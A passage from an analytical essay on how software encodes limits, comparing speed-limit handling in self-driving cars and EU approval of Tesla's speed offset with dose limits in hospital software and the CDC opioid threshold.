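Even the flashing light can be misread. A typical one flashes about once a second and is dark for up to half that time, so a single image may show a working light as dark. The software needs at least a second or so of video, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

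Errors also accumulate when a predicate depends on several facts. If the software gets the zone's location, the posted hours and the school calendar right 97% of the time each, and the errors are unrelated, it gets all three right only 91% of the time.

Measured performance on real roads has been much worse than that. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily driving in Queensland with a Tesla Model Y. Zheng, a professor of civil engineering, and his colleagues had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that depend on the hour, such as school zones. The article doesn't give the number of zones, and a cautious driver may intervene before it is necessary, but caution alone is unlikely to explain so high a rate. In one case, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, hours after school had ended. The camera had evidently read the number,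 but the software either failed to read the hours or had no place for them in its formula.

The two kinds of mistake differ greatly in the harm they do. Driving slowly past an empty school at eight in the evening irritates the driver behind, but ignoring the limit at half past eight in the morning puts children at risk.

### The American files

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a file on Tesla's robotaxis in school zones on 9 October 2026. The robotaxis drive themselves, though some carry a human safety monitor. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), someone petitioned for an investigation on 23 September, alleging that the cars exceed posted limits in active school zones, and linked to three videos. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes or injuries.

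As of mid-October, NHTSA was still deciding whether to grant the petition, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The file so far shows only that the allegation was made, not whether it is true or how often the speeding happens. Video of a car passing a flashing light too fast may not identify the cause on its own, because only the car's internal data can show whether the software missed the light or detected it and sped anyway.

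A much larger investigation began a year earlier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers traffic violations by Teslas equipped with the supervised system, about 2.88 million cars in all. Electrek reports 58 incidents, including cars running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes. In its letter requesting data from Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA still refers to "allegations" of manoeuvres that "may constitute" violations. The agency asks both whether the system detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. The distinction is sensible because a car that never detected a red light needs a different repair from one that detected it and drove on.

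Collecting the evidence has been slow. In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that searching for words likely to describe a violation returned many unrelated items, and that 8,313 records still needed manual review. By March the company needed more time for two other requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 13 April. A car that has misjudged a signal would not detect its own violation, which may be part of why people had to review the records by hand.

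A separate NHTSA investigation concerns perception more directly. It began with four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and had grown to cover nine incidents by March 2026.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop sign signal that it is loading or unloading children. Like the speed limit in an active school zone, this rule applies only under temporary conditions. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted around twenty illegal passes that autumn, some after Waymo said it had updated the software. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later.

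In Atlanta, a Waymo car was filmed pulling out of a driveway and going around the front of a stopped school bus. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If so, the car failed to perceive the signals, but the rule may also have been poorly encoded. A person who sees children getting off a stopped school bus will assume that its lights are on, even if the bus hides them. A predicate that is true only when the camera detects a flashing light leaves out that inference.

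### 160 milligrams per kilogram

Hospitals have had a version of this problem for longer. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed one case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the university's children's hospital was due his usual antibiotic, one tablet containing 160 mg of the ingredient that determines the dose. He weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital dosed children under 40 kg by weight, so his doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, or 193 mg. A pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to 160 mg to match the tablet. The doctor typed 160 into a field whose unit was milligrams per kilogram.

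The software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and got 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets. The doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed overdose warnings, and a robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but the barcode scanner confirmed that the dose matched the order. The boy took them all and had a seizure, but survived.

The arithmetic was correct, and the dose limit worked, since it produced the warnings, but the software interpreted a number incorrectly. A hard limit would still have stopped the order, even if it had been set at ten times the normal dose. The scanner did not catch the error because it compared the tablets with the order, which was already wrong.

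Wrong weights defeat a check in a similar way. The invented infusion from earlier has a maximum of 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Suppose a doctor orders 8 for a 20 kg child, but somebody has entered the child's weight in pounds, so the record reads 44 kg. The hospital's software multiplies by 44 to get the flow rate, and the pump divides by 44 to check it. The error cancels out, so the pump calculates a dose of 8, within the limit, while the child receives 17.6.

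If the nurse weighs the child again and enters 20 into the pump, the pump also calculates 17.6 and raises an alert. But for an order of 4, it would calculate 8.8, more than twice the intended dose but still below the limit.

A wrong library entry can be just as hard to detect. If the bag holds twice the concentration the nurse selects, the patient gets twice the dose the pump displays. Selecting the wrong care area or drug can also go unnoticed, as with the swapped drugs in Kuitunen and colleagues' tests.

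### Taking the lower limit

When a camera and a map give different speed limits, the simplest remedy is to obey the lower one. In Brussels this would have kept the limit at 30 wherever the camera had read the sign, if the software had also retained that limit for the rest of the zone. How much the remedy helps in general depends on whether the same errors appear in both sources. Suppose each source gives a limit that is too high on 10% of streets and too low on 3%.

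| Method | Limit too high | Limit too low |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone or map alone | 10% | 3% |
| Lower of the two, unrelated errors | 1% | 6% |
| Lower of the two, identical errors | 10% | 3% |

If the two sources' errors are unrelated, the dangerous mistake becomes ten times rarer, but the car drives too slowly on twice as many streets. The second source adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first, which could happen if the mapping company built its map using the same model of camera.

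Whether the price is worth paying depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the true limit is the lower one, the car should slow down when

p × harm of speeding > (1 − p) × cost of driving too slowly

On a city street, driving at 50 in a 30 zone might be twenty times as bad as driving at 30 on a 50 road. The car should then slow down whenever the probability that the limit is 30 is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. On a motorway, slowing down can be the worse mistake. If the camera picks up a 30 sign from a slip road while traffic is moving at 120 km/h, braking hard could cause a pile-up. The car could instead slow at 2 metres per second squared, which would take 12.5 seconds and about 260 metres to reach 30. That leaves time to look for other evidence and stop braking if the sign doesn't apply.

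In medicine, too, the lower figure is not always safer. If a child's weight could be 20 kg or 44 kg, using 20 prevents an overdose, but it would give a 44 kg patient less than half the dose ordered. That may not matter for an hour if the drug is an antibiotic, but it could be fatal if the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure. In that case, the only good answer is to weigh the patient or find a reliable record at once.

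### Better facts, and people to ask

No method of choosing between sources helps if they all miss the lower limit. Zheng suggests that road agencies repeat speed signs along a road and supply reliable speed-limit information. If misses were independent, a camera that misses one sign in ten would miss three in a row once in a thousand times, but low sun or heavy rain could easily hide all three. Queensland's transport department sponsors Zheng's chair, but the advice is unlikely to be self-serving because following it would cost the department money.

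Hospital software can similarly compare a new weight with the patient's last one, or with the normal range for a child's age, and flag an entry of 70 kg for a six-year-old. A second source helps only if its information did not come from the first, so weighing the patient again is better than consulting another copy of the record.

The remaining option is to ask a person, but this works badly if the software has already suggested the wrong answer. The driver in Brussels was supposed to catch the system's mistakes while its screen kept showing 50. After passing the sign at the edge of the zone, the driver might have had nothing else to go by. A screen that showed no limit, or showed both 30 and 50 with a question mark, would give the driver a better reason to look at the street.

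In San Francisco, the software displayed two warnings, but they were much like the many others that staff dismiss every day. "This order is for 38½ tablets" would have been a better message, because people don't need to know the maximum dose to find that strange. A pump can usually wait for confirmation, since the nurse is at the bedside. A robotaxi has to contact a remote operator, and at 50 km/h it travels about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it should slow to the lower limit before requesting confirmation.

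## When a faithfully encoded limit defeats its purpose

A limit can do harm even when the software has the right number and the right facts. An insurer may enforce a figure meant as advice as a strict cutoff. A hospital may keep using a figure after the science behind it has changed. And a system rewarded for speed may treat a maximum as a target.

### How 90 milligrams became a cutoff

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2016) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's dose to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day or more, using the conversion described earlier, or to "carefully justify" doing so. The guideline did not cover cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. For patients already above 90 MME, it told doctors to explain the risks and offer to reduce the dose gradually.

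The limit of 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day never separated safe doses from unsafe ones. Studies found that the risk of overdose was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME as it was below 20, and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high above 100. The CDC's experts could not identify a safe threshold. Among veterans with chronic pain who died of an opioid overdose, the median prescribed dose was 60 MME, so at least half had been prescribed doses well below 90.

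Written as a formula, the advice is roughly

G((dose rises ∧ new dose ≥ 90) ⇒ justified)

A cutoff is shorter:

G(dose < 90)

The number in the second formula matches the guideline. But a patient who has taken 120 MME a day for years violates that formula every day, while satisfying the first because the dose isn't rising. The second formula also omits the option to justify a higher dose, and it applies to cancer patients unless someone excludes them.

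States, insurers and pharmacies wrote many versions of the limit. The Arizona Legislature's *32-3248.01. Schedule II controlled substances* bans new prescriptions above 90 MME but exempts the continuation of a prescription from the previous 60 days. Maine set its own limit of 100 MME and applied it to existing patients too. According to the preamble of a later bill, the Maine Legislature's *SP0338, LD 1031, item 1*, doctors were working with patients above 100 to bring them down to the limit by July 2017. The case study *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* found daily limits of 45 or 50 MME at four insurers and 90 or more at another four. The guideline had recommended only that doctors reassess the benefits and risks at 50. Walmart's pharmacies limited prescriptions to seven days or 50 MME, according to the California Medical Association's *AMA says Walmart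 "refusal to fill" policy interferes* (2019).

| Source of the limit | Daily dose | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline, 2016 | 90 MME | The doctor avoids the increase or justifies it |
| Arizona law | 90 MME | No new prescription above it, with exceptions |
| Maine law | 100 MME | No prescription above it, with exceptions |
| One public insurer | 45 MME | Daily limit on prescriptions |
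| Medicare pharmacy alert | 90 MME | The pharmacist consults the doctor |
| Optional Medicare alert | 200 MME | The claim stops unless someone overrides it or the insurer approves it |

For patients on long-term opioids, insurers, pharmacies and employers may have mattered more than state law. The American Medical Association says that more than 35 states and many insurers and pharmacies turned the guideline's thresholds for dose and quantity into "hard law and inflexible policy". But the review *Opioids and Chronic Pain* counts 23 states with laws on dose or duration by mid-2017, and in all but four these laws covered only acute pain. The review suggests that healthcare organisations feared being sued if their doctors departed from the guideline, though it describes this as an impression and found no systematic study.

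The Medicare alerts, which Duran (2026) describes in *Contract Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Part D Opioid Safety Edits*, a memo to insurers, are closer to what the guideline recommended. The software adds up a patient's opioid prescriptions, and if the total reaches 90 MME, the pharmacist asks the doctor to confirm the prescription. If the doctor confirms it, the pharmacist can enter an override code. Patients are exempt if they have cancer-related pain or sickle cell disease, or are in a hospice or long-term care home. Duran says insurers should not use the alerts as prescribing limits. But the software checks the total dose, not whether it has risen, so a patient whose dose has been stable for years can still trigger the alert.

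### What happened when doses came down

Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, followed 100,031 insured long-term patients and found that the share whose doses were reduced rose from 10.5% in 2008 to 22.4% in 2017. In almost a fifth of these reductions, the dose fell by more than 10% a week at its fastest. Under the guideline, 10% a week was a reasonable starting point, and people who had taken opioids for years might need something closer to 10% a month. The rise began well before 2016, so the guideline can't explain all of it.

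Several studies then examined what happened to such patients.

| Study | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022 | 19,377 on long-term opioids | Overdose or withdrawal 1.57 times as frequent one to two years after a reduction began as before it, and mental health crises 1.52 times |
| *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering* | 199,836 on stable doses | Slightly more overdoses and suicides after gradual reduction, and no significant difference after abrupt stopping |
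| *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* | New long-term users of higher doses | Fewer overdoses when reduction began within three months |

None of these studies assigned patients to treatments at random. Doctors may reduce doses for the patients they are most worried about, which would make reduction look more dangerous than it is. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (2022) compared patients with themselves at an earlier date, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people but not of a decline in health that prompted the reduction. The surprising result for abrupt stopping in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* could mean either that stopping abruptly was no worse or that the estimate was too imprecise to show that it was.

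The third study doesn't necessarily contradict the others. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* looked at people who had only recently reached a high dose, so their bodies had had less time to adapt. Reducing a dose early may be safe even if reducing it after ten years is not. If so, the length of treatment matters as much as the dose, and a limit based only on dose will treat the two groups alike.

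Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline, objected to these uses of it in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019). They wrote that people had used the advice on 90 MME to justify abruptly ending prescriptions or insurance cover, although it does not address stopping a dose that a patient already takes. The 2022 revision, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues), took the numbers out of the main recommendation, which now tells doctors to avoid raising doses to levels where the extra benefit is likely to be small compared with the extra risk. The supporting text still advises them to pause before reaching 50 MME, because the experts consulted wanted a benchmark but feared that a number in the recommendation itself would be treated as an absolute limit. The revision also says that governments and health systems should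 not turn its advice into absolute limits.

### The case for a firm number

Doctors had relied on their own judgement before, with terrible results. According to the 2022 guideline, opioid prescribing in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, and deaths from prescription opioids rose about as much. Prescribing had been falling since 2012, and it fell faster after the CDC published a dose threshold. A threshold also helps a doctor in a ten-minute appointment with a patient pleading for more, because it makes a refusal less personal.

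Limits with generous exceptions can achieve very little. *Association of State Opioid Duration Limits With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* examined seven-day limits in Massachusetts and Connecticut. Prescriptions after surgery became slightly smaller in Massachusetts, but not in Connecticut. Possible reasons are that doctors could use their professional judgement to exceed the limit, and that the limit was very loose. Two tablets every four hours for a week comes to 84 tablets. Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, which favours tighter prescribing, called the American Medical Association's campaign to remove dose limits "regressive".

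These are good reasons to be firm about starting patients on high doses, but much weaker reasons to force down the dose of someone who has taken 120 MME for a decade, because part of the danger there comes from lowering the dose. Arizona's exception for continuing prescriptions separates the two cases with one condition that software can check from pharmacy records. The exception is cruder than asking doctors to justify each decision, but it keeps the most important part of the original advice.

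### When the science changes but the software doesn't

Software checks many doses against an estimate of kidney function. The Cockcroft–Gault formula described earlier does not use race, but the equations that most American laboratories later adopted did. The first raised the estimate by 21% if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor raised it by 16%. Researchers had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. They attributed this to greater muscle mass, for which there was little evidence.

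In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that estimates kidney function without using race. Lesley Inker and colleagues published it that year in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. A hospital whose software still used the 2009 equation would apply the same dose thresholds as hospitals that had switched, but to different estimates of kidney function.

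Metformin, a common diabetes drug, shows the effect. Its American label rules it out when the estimate is below 30. Here are the results for two invented 70-year-old men:

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dl) | 2009 estimate | 2021 estimate | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.4 | 31 | 28 | Metformin is now ruled out |
| Not Black | 2.2 | 29 | 31 | Metformin is no longer ruled out |

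The update lowers the estimate of kidney function for Black patients, so some will lose a drug or get a smaller dose. But the old adjustment made their kidneys look healthier, which could delay referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. From 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost this way.

Both estimates are also rough. In Inker and colleagues' data, about one estimate in seven from the new equation was more than 30% away from measured kidney function. A doctor would treat 28 and 31 as practically the same, but a program with a threshold at 30 forbids the drug at 28 and allows it at 31.

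The conversion table for opioids has changed too. Under the 2016 guideline, 1 mg of hydromorphone equaled 4 mg of morphine, and under the 2022 revision it equals 5 mg. A patient taking 20 mg a day therefore went from 80 MME to 100 on the same dose. Software with a threshold of 90 gives an alert for this dose only if it has the new table. Updating the table without reconsidering the threshold makes the limit stricter without anyone having decided to change it.

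### Versions and expiry dates

A hospital can reduce this problem by storing more than the number. An entry for metformin could give the threshold, the equation used to estimate kidney function, the source and its date, the person responsible and the next review date. When an equation changes, staff can search for every limit that depends on it. After an injury, investigators can also use the record to establish which version was running that day.

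Such a record works only if somebody watches the source for changes and knows where all the copies are. A laboratory might change its equation in a week while a calculator in the pharmacy keeps the old one, leaving the same patient with two estimates. Running the same test case, such as one of the men in the table, through every system and checking that the answers match would expose the mismatch.

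Expiry dates suit limits that have a natural end. A 50 km/h limit for roadworks can carry the contractor's completion date, after which the car checks for new evidence of the speed limit. A maximum dose has no such date, so the hospital has to decide what the software should do when the review is overdue. Letting the limit lapse removes a protection for patients, while blocking the drug may leave them without treatment. Keeping the old limit and alerting the pharmacy department is usually the least bad choice, but only if someone there acts on the alert.

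A review does not guarantee change either. The race adjustment survived one in 2009, when researchers replaced the first equation but kept a smaller version of the adjustment. Insurers resubmit their settings for Medicare's alert each August, which works much like an expiry date. Yet the threshold for 2027 is still 90 MME, almost four years after the CDC removed that figure from its recommendation. Duran's memo cites the 2022 guideline, so the Medicare agency clearly knows about the revision. Keeping 90 may be reasonable for an alert that only prompts a phone call, but a reader who sees the number in current software could easily assume that current medical advice includes it too.

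### Why an optimiser drives at the limit

An engineer who encodes only the maximum speed, and not the duty to drive safely, leaves the optimiser no reason to go any slower. Suppose the reward is 4 points for each km/h of speed, v:

maximise 4v subject to v ≤ 30

Every extra km/h brings more reward, so the best policy drives at exactly 30. Now suppose the street is narrow and lined with parked cars, and the designer subtracts 0.1v² for the danger to people who might step out:

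maximise 4v − 0.1v² subject to v ≤ 30

The best speed is now 20. On a wide, empty street, the danger might be only 0.05v². The best speed would then be 40, but the limit would hold the car at 30. A cautious person makes this kind of trade-off without using a formula.

The difference matters even though both speeds are legal. Say a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car with the one-second reaction time and dry-road braking assumed earlier. At 20 km/h the car stops after about 7.6 metres. At 30 km/h it would need 13 metres, so it hits the child at about 24 km/h.

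Driving at the limit also leaves no room for error. If a car's speed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, a target of 30 km/h puts it over a 30 km/h limit half the time. A target of 28 cuts this to about 2%. Designers can therefore set the target below the limit, but a fixed margin deals only with measurement and control errors. To slow down beside parked cars, the policy needs a reward that reflects the danger, or examples of drivers slowing down there.

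Dosing systems have this problem only if their reward keeps rising with the dose. A controller with a blood pressure target of 65 mmHg gets no extra reward for going higher, so it will normally stop increasing the drug before the maximum dose. A controller rewarded for every further reduction in reported pain may go straight to the maximum and stay there. Institutions can also turn a limit into a target. In Maine, doctors with patients above the statutory limit of 100 MME made 100 their target dose, although nothing suggests that it was the right dose for any of those patients.

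### Is it dangerous to obey the speed limit?

Many drivers would object that a car keeping strictly to the limit is a hazard. An opinion piece on Electrek says that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while the traffic around it does 60. On this view, the danger comes from differences in speed, which lead to overtaking, tailgating and sudden braking.

The classic evidence is David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), which compared the speeds of about 10,000 vehicles in crashes with speeds measured on the same American highways. Crash involvement followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point a little above the average speed. Charles Lave's *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 MPH Limit* (1985) compared US states and found that death rates were more closely related to the spread of speeds than to the average speed.

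Critics of Solomon's study pointed out that the speeds of the crashed vehicles came largely from police and driver reports. Many of the slow vehicles were also about to turn or had just joined the road, so their drivers were not choosing to travel slowly. When West and Dunn excluded turning vehicles from a similar analysis in 1971, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

In *Is the Claim That "Variance Kills" an Ecological Fallacy?* (2002), Gary Davis criticised the comparisons between roads or states. Suppose, for example, that each driver's risk depends only on their own speed and doubles with every 5 km/h. On one road everybody drives at 60 km/h, with a risk of 1. On another, half drive at 50 and half at 70, with risks of 0.25 and 4. The average speed is the same, but the second road has just over twice the average risk. Its slow drivers are still the safest on either road,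 and making them speed up would cause more crashes.

The best evidence on cities that I know of supports the same conclusion. Craig Kloeden and colleagues, in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in Adelaide and compared them with 604 cars passing the same places at similar times. In zones with a limit of 60 km/h, the risk roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. Cars travelling below the limit showed no increase in risk. The study is small and old, and none of the cars were self-driving, but it avoids the worst problems of the highway research because it excluded cars that were turning or manoeuvring.

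The argument is strongest on a fast motorway, where a car doing 80 km/h among traffic doing 120 forces other drivers to react to a difference of 40 km/h. An abrupt drop in speed is worse. In a 30 km/h zone, a driver doing 44 approaches a car travelling at the limit at a difference of only 14 km/h, and the people in both cars are protected by bumpers and seat belts. Pedestrians have no such protection and gain nothing from the two cars travelling at the same speed. Software that brakes gently before the sign and then holds 30 km/h avoids most of the danger to the driver behind.

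### Tesla's comparison with other cars

Tesla uses a version of the traffic-flow argument, as in the September 2026 study that Claims Journal mentioned, and its request for European exemptions includes an analysis with figures for a similar claim. Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet and dropped those below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it was going faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

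Tesla selected only moments when the car was exceeding the limit its system had detected and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. The figures therefore can't show how often the cars speed or what they do on an empty street. If the only other vehicle is directly ahead, its speed is the median, and a car following it can't go faster for long without running into it. Some of the agreement between the car's speed and the median would therefore appear however the software chose its speed.

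The analysis also compares speeds, not crashes, so it shows at most that the cars drive like the drivers around them. Whether that is safe depends on how those drivers behave. Tesla presents the feature partly as a way to correct a detected limit that is too low. Surrounding traffic can help identify that error, for instance when a camera has read a sign meant for a slip road. In Brussels, the detected limit was usually too high, and matching drivers who were themselves speeding would not have corrected it.

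Traffic speed also becomes less informative as more cars match it. If most cars on a street copy the others, a few fast drivers can set the speed for everyone. But on a street with one lane in each direction, a single car doing 30 holds everyone behind it to 30.

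## Who has the authority to set the encoded threshold

A European driver can set Tesla's assistance system to exceed the posted speed limit by a chosen percentage. The maximum was 50% until November 2026 and is now 10%. No parliament voted on either maximum. Hospitals choose the dose at which a pump blocks an infusion, usually without review by an outside body.

### Four powers over one number

A threshold in software is the result of four decisions, and different people can make each one.

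| Decision | Speed of a Tesla in Europe | Dose from an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Legislature or road authority | Drug maker and regulator (label), professional societies (guidelines) |
| Choosing the threshold | Tesla offers a range and the driver picks a figure | Hospital pharmacists and clinicians |
| Approving the threshold | RDW, then the EU's member states | A committee of the same hospital |
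| Changing it in use | The driver on any trip, Tesla by software update | The nurse by overriding a soft limit, the pharmacy by updating the library |

A hospital makes the last three decisions itself. A council that sets a street's speed limit at 30 km/h has no say in those three, although the offset affects how fast cars drive there.

Regulators often approve a range instead of a single number. With the Omnipod 5, the manufacturer proposed a range of glucose targets, the FDA cleared it, and each user picks a target within it. Tesla's speed offset works the same way, except that the driver's choice also puts other people at risk.

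### Type approval and the exemption for new technology

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a member state's approval authority before selling a new type of vehicle or a major component. The manufacturer can choose which country's authority to ask, and the certificate is normally valid throughout the EU. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 certificates a year. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use.

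Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla's system could not get an ordinary certificate because it does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171. Tesla instead used an exemption under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which lets an authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

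1. One country's authority grants a provisional approval, valid only there.
2. Other member states may recognise it if they wish.
3. The European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in a technical committee. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
4. If the vote succeeds, the approval applies across the EU. If the states reject the system, the provisional approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

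A successful vote also affects other manufacturers, because the Commission must then adapt the general rules to the new technology. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) expects this to take around two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, objected to this in a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). It argued that a vote on one company's product amounts to a major policy decision, which the committee would make in private with no formal role for outside groups. It asked for public discussions before any vote. The objection is fair, because a figure that Tesla and a few ministries agree on could become the starting point for every manufacturer's rules.

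### The dispute over the speed offset

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026, with an offset of up to 50%. The figures below show what that permits, assuming the same one-second reaction time and dry-road braking as before.

| Posted limit | Stopping distance at the limit | At 10% over | At 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 15 m (33 km/h) | 23 m (45 km/h) |
| 50 km/h | 27 m | 31 m (55 km/h) | 50 m (75 km/h) |
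| 80 km/h | 55 m | 64 m (88 km/h) | 107 m (120 km/h) |

The offset sets a ceiling, so a car with a 50% offset will not necessarily drive 50% over the speed limit. Traficom says that the car's speed keeps adapting to the situation, and that the system cannot exceed the 120 km/h maximum on Finnish motorways.

Traficom also reports two justifications for the feature. One is the traffic-flow argument, and the other is that the system sometimes detects a limit that is too low, so the driver needs a way to raise the car's speed. An offset does this poorly. If the camera reads 30 on a 50 km/h road, a 50% offset allows only 45, and on a road where the system is right, the same offset allows the car to speed. The offset also adds to the error when the detected limit is too high, as it was in Brussels. A button for correcting the limit on one stretch of road would solve the problem Tesla describes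 without these drawbacks.

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's main roads, wrote to the EU committee on 30 April recommending a vote against Tesla's system unless the company removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). It wrote that letting automated systems exceed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". The Administration did not have a vote on the committee. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden there and was still working out its position in June.

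Denmark and Estonia had meanwhile allowed the system. A Danish official told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible when they use it, including for keeping to speed limits. An Estonian official said speeding remained a concern, but the country had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. InsideEVs reports that Tesla takes a similar position, saying the human is in control and can take over at any time.

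This reply establishes who is to blame after an offence, but Sweden was asking what a government should certify beforehand. It also overstates how much the driver decides. Ordinary cruise control set to 33 km/h holds that speed, whereas a 50% offset in a 30 km/h zone permits any speed up to 45 km/h and lets the learned policy choose from moment to moment. The driver can still brake, but must first notice the speed the software has chosen.

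### Is the offset legal?

ETSC went further than Sweden in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), asking governments to reject both the offset and the contextual setting, which matches the car's speed to the surrounding traffic.

Under UN Regulation 171, a system should determine the speed limit and show it to the driver, who can also set a maximum speed. Lawyers can therefore read the percentage offset in two ways. If it is a convenient way to enter a maximum speed, the driver has asked for 33 km/h, as with cruise control. If it is a standing instruction to exceed every limit the system detects, the system sets a new illegal speed at each sign without asking the driver. The second reading describes the feature better, because the driver chooses a percentage once and may not think about it again during the trip.

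Traficom, by contrast, compares the offset to cruise control. Even if ETSC is right that the offset breaches Regulation 171, it could still be allowed under Article 39, which permits exceptions to such rules. The committee would have to decide whether a car with the offset is as safe as one without it. But Article 39 does not change traffic law, so a driver at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone is still speeding.

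### How 50% became 10%

France refused Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in July, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026), and said in September that it would run its own tests. Under the German transport ministry's terms, reported on 6 October in *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026), a supervising driver could set the speed up to 10% above the limit, and Tesla had to change the system's name.

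France and Germany mattered so much because of the voting rule. Any four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block the required majority. Together they have about 34%, so with Sweden and almost any fourth country they could have stopped the approval.

On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a set of changes. Its own notice opens with the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), gives the details of the speed settings:

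- the maximum offset falls from 50% to 10%
- the offset returns to zero each time the car starts
- other speed-related functions are off unless the driver turns them on

RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the way the system drives. It also decided that it did not need to amend the original approval, and informed the nine other EU countries that had recognised the approval by then. Later that month, it accepted further restrictions, including a requirement to hold the steering wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*.

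It is hard to say who chose the 10%. On paper it was Tesla, since the company requested the changes, as Afonso reports, and RDW only approved them. But a month earlier the German ministry had named the same figure and the consequences of refusing it. The 10% looks more like the result of a negotiation than of a calculation about crashes. Governments can legitimately settle a disagreement this way, but an engineer can't tell from the result whether 5% or 15% would have been just as good.

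Resetting the driver's choice after each trip may matter as much as the cap. Previously, a driver could choose 50% in April and still be speeding by default in August. Now the driver has to ask for the extra speed on every trip, much as a nurse has to confirm each dose above a soft limit. Some drivers will do this out of habit, as nurses do.

Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Italy followed, bringing the number of countries that had accepted it to twelve by early December. On 4 December the French transport minister said that France would vote yes, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and a quick response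 to drivers' feedback.

The committee has met twice without voting, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). In its *Q&A* (2026), the campaign group ETSC describes a vote on that date as possible but not certain. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and Jakobi cites a Commission letter stating that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary. The 10% may therefore change again before it applies across the EU. It also falls short of Sweden's original demand for no ability to exceed the limit at all.

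### What the approver knows

Most of the evidence behind the approval is not public. RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving. It says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

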